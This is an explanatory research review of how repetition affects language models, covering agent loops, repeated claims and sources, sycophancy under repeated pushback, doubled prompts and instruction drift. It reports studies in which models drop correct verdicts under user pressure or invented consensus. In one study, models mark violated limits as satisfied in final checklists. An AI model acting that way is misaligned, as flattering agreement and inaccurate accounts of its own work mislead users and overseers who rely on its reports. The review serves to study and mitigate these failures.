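Runs with loops also failed more often. With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs in which it looped and 12% of the others. Some of this gap may exist because hard tasks cause both loops and failures.

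*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) provides evidence closer to Gumaan's case. Gemini-3-Flash often repeated the same call after an error or an empty result. When it chose one action at a time, it made at least one repeated call in 30% to 45% of tasks on two sets of questions. When the search tool returned only its top result, the rate on one set reached 66.9%.

Planning all the steps at once, and replanning only after a failure, cut that figure to 13.9%. The model still had the record of the failure when it replanned, so the improvement did not depend on hiding the failed call. Planning less often also gives a model fewer chances to repeat itself, and the study did not separate this effect from other possible causes.

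In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google describes a similar problem in an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to play Pokémon. Once the context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The model can accept more than a million tokens, so it had not run out of space. Google calls the observation anecdotal and gives no repeat rate or comparison with a shorter history.

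Past errors can also cause new errors that are not exact repeats. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and put wrong totals into the record of the model's earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. This happened even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when the record was correct.

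Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were the exception. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues saw no references to those answers in the models' reasoning, so the models may have ignored the errors instead of learning from them.

Some evidence suggests that stronger models do change course after a failure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR classified failed runs by cause. Repeating failed actions accounted for more than a third of 31 failures by GPT-4 but only 2 of 32 by o1, a later reasoning model. The difference is large, but the samples are small and cover only failed runs. The two models may also have failed at tasks of different difficulty.

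### Training an agent to move on

In larger agents, the counterpart to the decoder block is a harness that refuses to run a repeated call and returns the earlier result with a warning. In 71% of tasks, a Qwen3-8B agent with this harness still proposed a call it had already run, compared with 70% without the harness block. Reminding the agent that it was stuck did not reduce loops either.

Chen and colleagues had more success with training. They used each looping action as a bad example and the next useful change of approach in the same run as a good one. After training on 8,000 such pairs, Qwen3-8B looped in 6% of tasks instead of 57%, with older steps summarised in both cases. It proposed repeats in only 14% of tasks.

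Part of this improvement came from stopping sooner. The average run shrank from 15 steps to fewer than 5, while the share of tasks solved stayed at about 25%. But the trained agent also looped less at each stage of a run, so shorter runs cannot explain the whole drop in looping. A 32-billion-parameter model gained more from the same method. Its loop rate fell from 38.5% to 12.9%, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

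## Whether a repeated claim counts as evidence

A natural guess is that each copy of a claim makes a model slightly more likely to repeat it, until its answer changes. Suppose a chatbot would normally name Canberra as Australia's capital. If one line saying "The capital is Sydney" makes "Sydney" a slightly more likely answer, then by this reasoning a thousand copies should make it much more likely.

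Independent evidence does add up in this way. If a report is *r* times as likely to appear when a claim is true as when it is false, then *n* independent reports change the odds of the claim to

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times r^{\,n}$$

If a claim has a 1% chance of being true and *r* is 3, one report raises the chance to 2.9%, three independent reports raise it to 21%, and ten raise it to 99.8%. But if the ten reports are reprints of a single article, the last nine add nothing, and the chance should stay at 2.9%.

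The guess could therefore be wrong if the effect stops growing as copies are added, or if a model detects copies and gives them less weight than independent reports.

### Why the effect of copies levels off

Hu and colleagues, who followed a question with *N* copies of one assertion, ended each prompt with an answer cue. In one example, the question was how many months a certain American senator served, the repeated assertion was `"Five" is true.`, and the cue was "Answer:". They tracked the gap between two logits at the end of the prompt:

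$$g_N = z_{\text{asserted answer}} - z_{\text{original answer}}$$

The gap is negative while the model still prefers its original answer, and the answer flips when the gap passes zero. Hu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the gap approaches a fixed value as *N* grows. The proof goes through the model layer by layer:

1. In the first layer, every copy of a token has the same key and value. Copies differ only in their distance from the cue, which the model takes into account by rotating the keys (a method called RoPE). Rotation makes the attention scores rise and fall with distance, but only within fixed limits.
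2. The average of such a bounded wave settles as the number of copies grows. A head's output is a ratio of two averages of this kind, so it settles too.
3. The rest of the layer turns nearly equal inputs into nearly equal outputs, so the layer's result also settles.
4. In later layers the copies are no longer identical, because the tenth has more text before it than the second. But late copies become more and more alike, so the same argument applies again, up to the final logits.

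The proof assumes that RoPE is the model's only source of information about position, that the model's internal vectors stay within a fixed size, and that its context window is infinite. No real model meets the last condition. The proof also doesn't show how quickly the effect levels off, which might take five copies or fifty thousand. It doesn't rule out that the effect rises and then falls, as Wang found for repeated nouns measured in a later sentence.

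The question has a fixed length, so its share of attention in every layer shrinks towards zero as the copies multiply. Taken literally, the proof therefore implies that the model's output in the limit depends only on the repeated sentence and the last token of the cue. Hu and colleagues describe the limit as dependent on the question, but that description better fits long, finite prompts, where the question still gets some attention.

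### How many copies it takes to flip an answer

An invented example shows how levelling off can decide whether an answer flips. Suppose each copy of a claim adds $e^2$, about 7.39, to the sum in the attention softmax, and all the other text adds 100. The copies' share of attention is then

$$a_N = \frac{7.39N}{100 + 7.39N}$$

Suppose also that the copies raise the false answer's logit by 4 times their share of the attention. The last two columns give the false answer's probability when the right answer starts 3 or 5 logits ahead and these are the only two possible answers.

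| Copies | Share of attention | Logits added | Probability, lead of 3 | Probability, lead of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 7% | 0.28 | 6.2% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 42% | 1.70 | 21% | 3.6% |
| 41 | 75% | 3.01 | 50.2% | 12% |
| 100 | 88% | 3.52 | 63% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 3.95 | 72% | 26% |

The copies overturn a 3-logit lead for the correct answer at the 41st copy but never overturn a 5-logit lead. Most of the effect comes early. The first ten copies add 1.7 logits, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.4. Even with the 5-logit lead, sampling would produce the false answer about a quarter of the time after 1,000 copies.

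*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) separates the push from the lead in the same way when it measures how users' suggestions affect models. A flip requires a push at least as large as the lead, so a model that flips less often may have started with larger leads. The study therefore compares suggestions on questions where the leads are similar.

The example simplifies by keeping the lead fixed. In a real model, part of the lead depends on attention to the question, and that part could shrink as the copies take up more of the attention. An answer that stays the same after 1,000 copies might therefore still change if more are added.

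### Tests with up to 1,000 copies

Hu and colleagues tested six open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,769 multiple-choice questions and 561 short-answer questions. Some answers flipped almost at once, others flipped only after many copies, and some did not flip at all.

The researchers then checked how much each layer's contribution to the gap still varied at 1,000 copies. When they counted a layer as settled if its contribution varied by up to 10% of the total shift, between 87% and 100% of layers had settled, depending on the model and question set. With a 1% threshold, between 34% and 95% had settled. Next-token probabilities also levelled off. This is good evidence that these models approach a plateau, although some had not quite reached it.

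Hu and colleagues also estimated the limit of the gap for each question and used its sign to predict whether the answer would flip. Average accuracy was between 80% and 86%. But the estimate uses the model's internal states from a run with the same number of copies, so it cannot predict from a short prompt how the model will answer a long one.

The reported scores also suggest that the method rarely identified both kinds of answer. Alongside accuracy, the paper gives an F1 score, which measures how well a method finds one chosen outcome. If a method with accuracy *a* never correctly predicts the other outcome, its F1 score must be

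$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{1+a}$$

For Falcon3-7B, this formula converts an accuracy of 96.1% to 98.0%, exactly the reported score. Nearly all the scores for five of the six models fit the formula to within about a percentage point, so almost every correct prediction was of the same outcome, presumably a flip. The test provides little evidence about whether the method can identify answers that repetition cannot change, which is the more surprising part of the theory.

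### Bounded influence can still be too much

Hu and colleagues conclude that repeated assertions do not act as accumulating evidence. They are right that the influence of copies has a ceiling, but that influence can grow over many copies before reaching it. In the example above, each of the first 41 copies brings the flip closer, so extra copies still matter when someone repeats a claim five or ten times.

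A ceiling also does not show that a model ignores evidence. An ideal reasoner who recognised the copies would adjust its answer only for the first one. A model that keeps shifting its answer between the second copy and the forty-first gives the copies too much weight, even if it eventually levels off. Testing whether a model treats copies as evidence requires comparing their effect with that of independent reports, which Hu and colleagues did not do.

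Levelling off is also compatible with the near-certain copying that Yan and colleagues found when they repeated "Answer is A". Raising a token's probability from 3% to 99% takes about 8 logits, so a bounded effect can be enough. Yan and colleagues also measured the output straight after the repeated words, while Hu and colleagues measured it after a new cue. A model could complete `"Five" is` with "true" nearly every time and still answer the question with a different number.

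### Copies compared with independent reports

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared copied reports with other kinds of repeated reports. They gave four models news reports from invented outlets and asked them to judge whether a claim was true. The table shows how often each model accepted 80 false claims about invented people. Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of them.

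| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Five copies from five outlets | 55% | 78% | 100% | 86% |
| Ten copies from ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
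| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

For the two smaller models, three copies of a report were far more convincing than one. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted nearly everything after a single report, so extra copies could add almost nothing. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically reliable.

When the models could also answer "Unsure", however, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three copies of that report, and 100% after three differently worded reports.

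The two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. For Llama 3.2, prompt length may explain the drop. When Metales and colleagues put three copies among seven reports about other claims, which made the prompt as long as the one with ten copies, acceptance fell to 40%, close to the 44% for ten copies. Prompt length does not explain the drop for phi4, which accepted 93% of claims in the same test. Some of phi4's answers to the longer prompts ran past the length limit and were counted as not accepting the claim, but these were probably too few to explain much of the drop.

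The names of the outlets mattered as much as the repeated text. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, so it was responding to the apparent number of sources. Counting sources is reasonable, but the model should have taken the identical wording as a sign that the sources were not independent. Different wording is only weak evidence of independence, because an outlet can rewrite another's story without checking it.

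A note that all the copies came from one wire story made no reliable difference to the two smaller models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims without the note and none with it. An ideal reasoner would treat three copies from one source like a single report. Gemini accepted 64% of claims after a single report, so the note did more than correct for double counting, perhaps because it also worked as a warning about the source.

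Repetition had less effect on claims that contradicted what the models already knew. Three copies raised phi4's acceptance of such claims from 7% to 24%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6% to 16%. This fits the example of the two leads, since a model starts with little or no lead against a claim about a person it has never encountered.

Real sources are often only partly independent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) models this with reports that share a source but each add some noisy information, and calculates the exact probability an ideal reasoner would reach at four levels of dependence. A second report of this kind deserves some weight, but less than full weight, so deleting it would also be a mistake.

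This problem arises with medical papers because several may report on the same clinical trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models give such papers too much combined weight, even when they can recognise the shared trial. It also cites a test in which paraphrased repetition persuaded models more than distinct supporting documents did.

Software can remove copies before the model reads them, rather than relying on the model to discount them. Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into a stream of 15,084 real news articles and showed the model only one report from each group of detected copies. When the false claims spread through exact copies, this filter cut phi4's acceptance rate for them from 57–67% to 9% and Llama 3.2's from 56–62% to 7%. It also lowered acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and about 10 for Llama 3.2.

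Copies are easy to find only when the wording stays close to the original. A detector based on text similarity caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles rewritten by language models. A second detector, which looks for new names of people and places, caught most of those rewrites but recognised only 17% of the real articles that drew on the same source.

### When a user keeps insisting

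When a user repeats a claim over several turns, rather than in one block of a single prompt, the model's replies between the repetitions become part of the context. The user's persistence may also suggest confidence or annoyance, and training can make a model overly agreeable. The convergence proof does not cover such conversations, because the text between the repetitions keeps changing.

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with a user even when this makes its answer less accurate. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for sycophancy in long conversations, distinguishes sycophancy from a justified change of mind. In its example, a team lead believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model should keep saying that the intent is unproven if the team lead only insists, but it should change its view if the team lead produces a verified message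 in which the colleague admits it was deliberate.

Expressing doubt without giving a reason has long been enough to change many of a language model's answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an early result in which the question "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers on average, across ten models and seven tasks. That result covers a single challenge, so it doesn't show what repeating the question would do.

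Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) tested something close to pure repetition in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*. They assigned models a side in a debate and then sent the same message four times. Each message expressed disagreement without giving reasons and asked for a short response. They recorded the average turn at which each model abandoned its side, where a score near 5 means it almost never did. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 4.97 and GPT-4o 4.67, but the small open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.83.

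Qwen2.5-7B also changed sides 2.6 times per debate on average. If each repetition had only added weight to the user's view, the model would have changed sides once and stayed there. In small models, instruction tuning seems to greatly reduce how often the model keeps its side. After the first disagreement, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept its side in 15% of debates, compared with 71% for the version without this tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 45% and 94%. The larger models showed no such drop. Debate topics have no correct answer, so the test measures consistency more than accuracy. All of these models are also now old.

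*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were more sycophantic after several rounds of a wrong opinion than after one. Pushback without any content had much less effect on one of the models, Gemma-2-9B, flipping only 0.8% of its answers.

### Ten turns of pressure

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, gives the most detailed account of how the effect changes from turn to turn. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, judged questions such as whether a response was safe or whether an AI had written a text. The researchers then challenged each verdict for ten turns. Some verdicts had two options. Others used a five-point scale, and normally counted as changed only if they moved by at least two points.

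| Challenge | Two options, turn 1 | Two options, turn 10 | Five points, turn 1 | Five points, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| A counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| An expert who disagrees | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Three reviewers who disagree | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| All four of these, in random order | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
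| New arguments from another model | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

The figures show the share of verdicts that differed from the original. In the first three rows, repetition barely raised this share after the second turn. The effect of the claim about three reviewers levelled off around the fourth turn. Only the last kind of challenge, in which another model read the conversation and wrote a new argument each time, kept changing verdicts through all ten turns.

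One message about three reviewers changed more verdicts than ten repetitions of the message about a single expert. This resembles the result for invented news outlets, where the apparent number of sources had a large effect. The reviewers were invented too, so the models were treating a made-up consensus as evidence. But the message about them also contained three arguments instead of one, and the study did not separate the effect of more reviewers from the effect of more argument.

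The abstract of *Jagged Judges* gives a higher range for new arguments, 62% to 91%. In that range, a verdict counts as changed if any of three persuading models succeeded, so the lower figures in the table are better for comparing new arguments with the other challenges.

The researchers had also chosen mostly difficult, borderline items. On a random sample from one of the safety datasets, ten turns of mild doubt changed 19.6% of verdicts instead of 28.0%, and the claim about three reviewers changed 16.3% instead of 29.0%. New arguments still changed about 70%.

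Some of these changes might have happened without any pressure. Repeating the original request, or changing it in trivial ways, altered 2% to 9% of verdicts. The study did not test ten neutral follow-up messages, so it doesn't show how often a long conversation alone changes a verdict.

### What the user repeats, and how firm the answer was

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, did include such a control for a single challenge. They replayed the same conversation with and without the user's challenge and compared how often the final verdict changed. The eleven models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and the main test used 240 short moral dilemmas.

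A model's response to one kind of challenge barely predicted its response to another. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control. When the user only expressed doubt, the difference was about 5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with 13 points for the opinion and 22 for the doubt. A result about users who repeat "are you sure?" may therefore not apply to users who repeat a claim.

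Challenges also shifted the models' answers much more when those answers already varied. Huang and Zhang had each model answer the same dilemma many times to see how evenly its answers split. On average across ten models, a challenge had an effect almost 40 points larger on dilemmas where the answers were divided than on those where they all agreed. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, as its answers did not shift on either kind.

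Similarly, *Jagged Judges* found that verdicts changed most often on the items where the nine models had disagreed with each other before any challenge. Both results fit the idea that a flip depends on how strongly the model favored its original answer as well as on the strength of the challenge, although neither study measured logits.

When pushback changes a model's answer, it often makes the answer worse. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that pushback turned 42% and 43% of two models' correct answers into wrong ones, but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. These rates are not directly comparable, because any change from a correct answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer can change to another wrong answer.

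In *Jagged Judges*, between 56% and 63% of the changes under the scripted challenges moved away from the correct verdict, and 70% did so under new arguments. The first range could occur even if the changes were random, because a judge that chose between two options and was right 60% of the time would then make 60% of its changes in the wrong direction. The figures show that pressure is a poor way to correct a model, but not that it affects correct verdicts more than wrong ones.

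## Repeating a prompt or an instruction on purpose

People repeat text on purpose in two ways. Some send the whole prompt twice in one message, hoping for a more accurate answer. Others restate a single instruction later in a long conversation, hoping the model will keep following it. These reminders are a remedy for instruction drift, a loss of compliance with an instruction that nobody has withdrawn or contradicted.

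### Sending the whole prompt twice

A multiple-choice question with its options in front shows how a second copy can help. Suppose the prompt is "A. Sydney, B. Canberra, C. Perth. Which of these is the capital of Australia?" Because of the causal mask, the model processes the three cities without access to the question, which might have been about the largest city or the one furthest west. Doubling the prompt changes this:

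| Part of the doubled prompt | Earlier text the model can use there |
|---|---|
| Options, first copy | None |
| Question, first copy | The options |
| Options, second copy | The options and the question |
| Question, second copy | Both copies of the options, and the question |

In the second copy, the model can process "Canberra" as a possible capital.

Leviathan and colleagues tested doubled prompts in early 2025 on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and told the models not to reason before answering. They used seven benchmarks and ran three of them in two versions, question first and options first, for 70 comparisons in total. The doubled prompt did significantly better than the single prompt in 47 comparisons and significantly worse in none. Their threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only three or four significant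 wins and about as many losses. The gains were larger when the options came first, as the explanation predicts.

Leviathan and colleagues designed two tasks to show what repetition can do, so the gains on them are a poor guide to ordinary prompts. In one, the model gets a list of 50 names and has to give the 25th. In the other, it has to find the item between two others. Including the prompt twice raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on the first task from 21.33% to 97.33%, and a third copy often helped further on both tasks. Padding the prompt without repeating it brought no gain.

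The doubled prompt did not make the answers longer. It did not make them slower either, except when Claude models received very long inputs.

### A second copy or a better order

Reordering a prompt can give the model the same access without adding text. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) compared several orders in 21 open models with up to 9 billion parameters, using questions about a reading passage.

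| Order of the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question, options, passage | 54.5% |
| Question, options, passage, options again | 62.8% |
| Passage, question, options | 69.3% |

Repeating the options recovered just over half of the accuracy lost to the poor order. Putting the passage first recovered all of it with a shorter prompt. The comparison is slightly uneven because only the options were repeated, while the question stayed before the passage.

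When Ok and Lee asked for the options word for word, the models reproduced them at least as accurately in the poor order as in the good one. The models could still retrieve the options, yet their answers in the poor order were hardly better than with no passage. The last position in the prompt can attend to both the passage and the options, but this was apparently too late to compare them properly.

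In a more direct test, Ok and Lee kept the text in the poor order but replaced the options' internal states in the middle and later layers with those from a run in the good order. Accuracy rose to 60.5%, so part of the problem lies in how the model has processed the options by the time it answers.

Images add a second reason to repeat a question. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) compared placing the question before an image with placing it after the image in five open models. Four of the five did worse with the question first, even though a question in that position can influence how the model processes the image. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B got 27.0% of question groups fully right with the question first and 35.1% with the question last.

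Abhinandan and colleagues then blocked attention from the answer position to the question. This lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points when the question came last but made no real difference when it came first. In the question-first order, hundreds of image tokens separated the question from the answer, and the model evidently made little direct use of the question.

Putting the question both before and after the image closed most of the gap, though moving it to the end would do the same. Repeating the image as well produced gains that no order with a single copy of each could, up to 19 percentage points over the best such order on one benchmark. With both repeated, the model processes the image a second time after it has seen the question, and a copy of the question also comes right before the answer.

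### Earlier null results, newer models and reasoning

A year before the work on doubled prompts, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) repeated only the question, up to five times, in *Asking Again and Again*. They found no statistically significant effect across five models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, on three sets of reading questions.

This null result mostly fits the explanation above. In their main setting, the passage came before the question, so even a single copy of the question could draw on the whole passage. They also put the question both before and after the passage, which lets the model process the passage with the question available. This should have helped but didn't. On one of the three question sets, the larger models already scored above 95%, which left little room for improvement, but scores on the other two were between about 50% and 73%, so extra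 access evidently doesn't always help.

Doubling a text prompt loses most of its benefit when the model reasons in writing before answering. When Leviathan and colleagues asked models to think step by step, doubling the prompt gave better results in 5 comparisons, worse results in 1 and ties in 22, only slightly better than chance. They suggest that models often begin their reasoning by restating the prompt, which already gives them a second copy. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) studies this restating in reasoning models and cites earlier work in which telling a model to restate or re-read the question improved its reasoning.

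Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report more recent figures in *Replay Before You Reply*. For text, they tested Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, on five benchmarks with each question written twice.

| Instruction to the model | Question once | Question twice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 50.4% | 53.4% |
| Default prompt, which allows reasoning | 77.8% | 78.4% |

Repeating the question raised scores by 3.1 points without reasoning, but by only 0.7 points when the model could reason. With reasoning, scores on some benchmarks were close to the maximum, but the gain was also below one point on a set of olympiad problems where the model scored only 48%. Reasoning itself raised scores by 27 points, about nine times as much as repeating the question did without reasoning.

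Zhang and colleagues repeated both the image and the question in tests with questions about images. Average scores on 12 benchmarks rose by 1.7 points for GPT-5.4 mini, 1.1 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These models are much newer than the ones in the 2025 tests, though none is the largest in its family. The result doesn't show whether repeating a text-only prompt still helps models this new.

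With images, the second copy still helped when the models could reason. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained 1.3 points when it answered directly and 1.4 when it could reason, and Qwen3.8-27B gained between 2.2 and 2.9 points at three levels of reasoning effort. This is plausibly because a model can write the question out again while it reasons but can't reproduce the image.

### What a reminder could restore

Suppose a user writes "answer in French" in the first message of a conversation, and by the thirtieth message the replies are in English. A reminder might bring the French back in one of three ways:

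- It could restore recall, if the model can no longer retrieve the rule from such a long context. Asking the model to state the rule would show this.
- It could restore recency, if the model can retrieve the rule but makes less use of it because so much text has come in between. Moving the only copy to the end would then work as well as adding one.
- It could add weight, meaning the rule's influence on the reply compared with everything else in the context, such as a long run of English replies.

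These can overlap, since a recent instruction may carry more weight just because it is recent. But they need different fixes, and a reminder that solves one may not help with another.

In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) measured drift with VerIFY, a benchmark of 28 rules that a program can check, such as starting every response with "Indeed" or never using the letter q. They placed a rule in the first message, followed it with up to 49 exchanges of trivia or small talk, and checked whether the model's next reply obeyed the rule. Llama3 70B's compliance fell from 62.5% in 10-turn trivia conversations to 49.3% in 50-turn ones.

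They then put the rule into every user message instead of only the first. They also varied the model's scripted earlier replies, which broke the rule, followed it or were unchanged from the source data. The table gives average compliance over three conversation lengths, first with one copy of the rule and then with a copy in every message.

| Model | Earlier replies broke the rule | Earlier replies unaltered | Earlier replies followed the rule |
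|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 14% to 11% | 37% to 37% | 66% to 64% |
| Llama3 8B | 21% to 34% | 42% to 53% | 68% to 85% |
| Gemma2 27B | 48% to 51% | 64% to 70% | 70% to 74% |
| Llama3 70B | 35% to 53% | 55% to 66% | 81% to 90% |

Repeating the rule helped three of the four models, but the earlier replies mattered more. In Llama3 70B, adding a copy of the rule to every message raised compliance from 35% to 53% when the earlier replies had broken it. With just one copy and earlier replies that followed the rule, compliance reached 81%. Without the rule, compliance was 35%, because a reply can avoid the letter q by accident, and compliant earlier replies raised that to 55%. The model's own replies are also repeated text, and here they worked as examples to copy.

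Putting the rule in every message also puts a copy in the last message, right before the reply, so this condition doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. A single copy in that position might have worked as well as fifty, but Robinette and colleagues did not test this.

### Mitigations in VerIFY

Robinette and colleagues also tested ways to recover after a slip. They inserted one reply that broke the rule into an otherwise compliant conversation, let the model continue for a few turns, and applied a remedy whenever a reply broke the rule. The table shows average compliance at the end.

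| Remedy | Gemma 7B | Llama3 8B | Gemma2 27B | Llama3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 62% | 46% | 80% |
| Repeat the rule | 63% | 65% | 78% | 84% |
| Explain the mistake and repeat the rule | 63% | 65% | 77% | 86% |
| Replace the bad reply with a corrected one | 64% | 61% | 52% | 80% |
| Explain, show a corrected reply and repeat the rule | 54% | 62% | 73% | 85% |
| Summarise the conversation and repeat the rule | 61% | 60% | 79% | 79% |
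| Give the rule a fixed share of attention | 41% | not tested | 83% | not tested |

A plain reminder helped every model, by 4 to 7 percentage points in three of them and by 31 in Gemma2 27B. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 79%" is the relative gain from the last remedy in Gemma2 27B, from 46.4% to 83.1%.

The large jump in Gemma2 27B may be specific to this setup. Replacing the bad reply should leave a fully compliant history, yet the model then complied only 41% of the time at 25 turns. In the earlier test, it complied 68% of the time with a compliant scripted history of the same length.

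In Gemma 7B, the remedy that combined all three elements reduced compliance, mostly with rules that forbid something. At 10 turns, compliance with these and other security rules fell from 61% to 44%. Robinette and colleagues attribute this to the extra mentions of the forbidden words. Their explanation fits what is known about priming, but they did not isolate this cause.

Giving the rule a fixed share of attention increases its weight without any extra copies. The method computes attention to the rule and attention to the rest of the context separately, then mixes the two outputs:

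$$\text{output} = \alpha\, A_{\text{rule}} + (1-\alpha)\, A_{\text{rest}}$$

With α at 0.6, the rule supplies 60% of the mixture however long the conversation gets. This setting worked better than any reminder in Gemma2 27B, but it badly damaged Gemma 7B, which often declined to answer. With α at 0.8 or above, Gemma 7B produced gibberish that sometimes still began with the required word.

All four models are old, and the tests put the rules in user messages, not in the system message where companies usually place them.

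### Stating a rule while breaking it

If drift came from lost recall, a model that broke a rule would also be unable to state it. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model received a research brief with five to eight firm limits, for example on budget or sample size, and developed a proposal over six turns. In the main condition, the user kept asking for improvements, such as "make it more novel" or "add one more component". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the limits in a separate copy of the conversation, so the answer never entered the main context.

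The models' restatements of the limits were 97% accurate on average, and most of the errors came from answers that hit a length cap. Many of the final proposals still violated at least one limit. Kruthof calls the share of runs with a correct restatement and a non-compliant proposal the "knows-but-violates" rate. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, this rate ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B.

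These rates depend heavily on the judge. With GPT-5.4 judging instead, they ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. In 91% of the runs it counted as departures, Opus considered a limit stretched rather than plainly violated. Human raters found clear violations in 37% of the pressured runs they checked, compared with 8% of single-turn proposals.

Drift doesn't explain all of these failures, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite already failed to comply fully in 42% of runs at the first turn. That rose to 79% at the second turn and 87% by the fifth. The content of the requests for improvement mattered, since adherence was about a third of a point lower on a four-point scale than when the user only wrote "Continue". None of the requests told the model to drop a limit, but adding a component makes it harder to stay within a budget.

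The brief stayed in the context throughout, so the restatements show that the model could find the rules when asked, but not that it was using them as it wrote. They still rule out simple forgetting, so a reminder could not have helped by restoring recall.

Kruthof tested a kind of reminder by making the model go over the brief again after the second and fourth turns. The knows-but-violates rate fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B and from 99% to 87% for Sonnet 4.6. For Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it fell by 4 points or less. Going over the brief makes the rules recent again, so having the rules too far back in the context doesn't seem to have been the main problem for those three models.

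Even a checklist at the end failed to catch the departures. A program found 229 cases across the five commercial models where the final checklist included a limit that the proposal had not met. The models had marked 223 of these limits as satisfied and none as broken. Kruthof advises checking the proposal itself against the limits, because a model that repeats the brief correctly may still depart from it.

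### What the reminder contains, and when it comes

A reminder doesn't have to repeat the original wording. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared several kinds of reminder in simulated conversations where a model played a persona. Repeating the full persona description, or asking the model to reflect on its role, slowed the model's drift from the persona by 22% to 38%. An instruction about the specific behaviour that had slipped slowed it by 87%.

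The researchers gave that instruction only when the persona had drifted past a threshold, but timing can't explain its advantage, because they also gave the request to reflect at such moments, with far less success. The model seems to have benefited more from being told what to change than from a second copy of something already in its context.

Regular reminders have had mixed results in agents. *From Plan to Action* (2026) reinserted a coding agent's plan into its context every five steps. This made DeepSeek-V3 follow the plan more closely but had little effect on the other models.

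A model can drift from its usual assistant manner in a long context for reasons other than length, and a reminder can work for reasons other than its content. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked models personal questions, such as their favourite programming language, in the middle of real coding sessions. Many models that normally disclaim any preference named one. For 17 of 23 models, a score out of 3 for the usual assistant manner was at least 0.3 points lower in the coding sessions than after meaningless filler of the same length. The drift could appear by the first measurement and did not grow steadily as the session went on.

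Ding and colleagues could restore the usual manner of nearly all the models they tried by inserting one short exchange that combined a reminder with an example of the right kind of answer. But placebo exchanges suggested a general reset, so almost any interruption may have produced part of the effect that a developer would credit to the reminder.

*DIAL* (2026) describes an alternative to adding text, a method that pushes the model's internal state towards a desired concept at every token. When the user specified the concept only once, the method preserved it through a conversation better than a prompt did. When the prompt restated the concept in every turn, combining the prompt with the method worked best, so reminders still helped.

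### When a second copy helps, and how to test it

Repeating an instruction can make a model easier to steer if the first copy came before material that the model needs to process with the instruction in mind, or if that copy is now thousands of tokens away. If the instruction already comes right before the reply, or the model will restate it while reasoning, another copy may add little but length. If a model can state a rule correctly but ignores it under other pressures, a more specific correction or a check on the output is more likely to work than a third or fourth copy.

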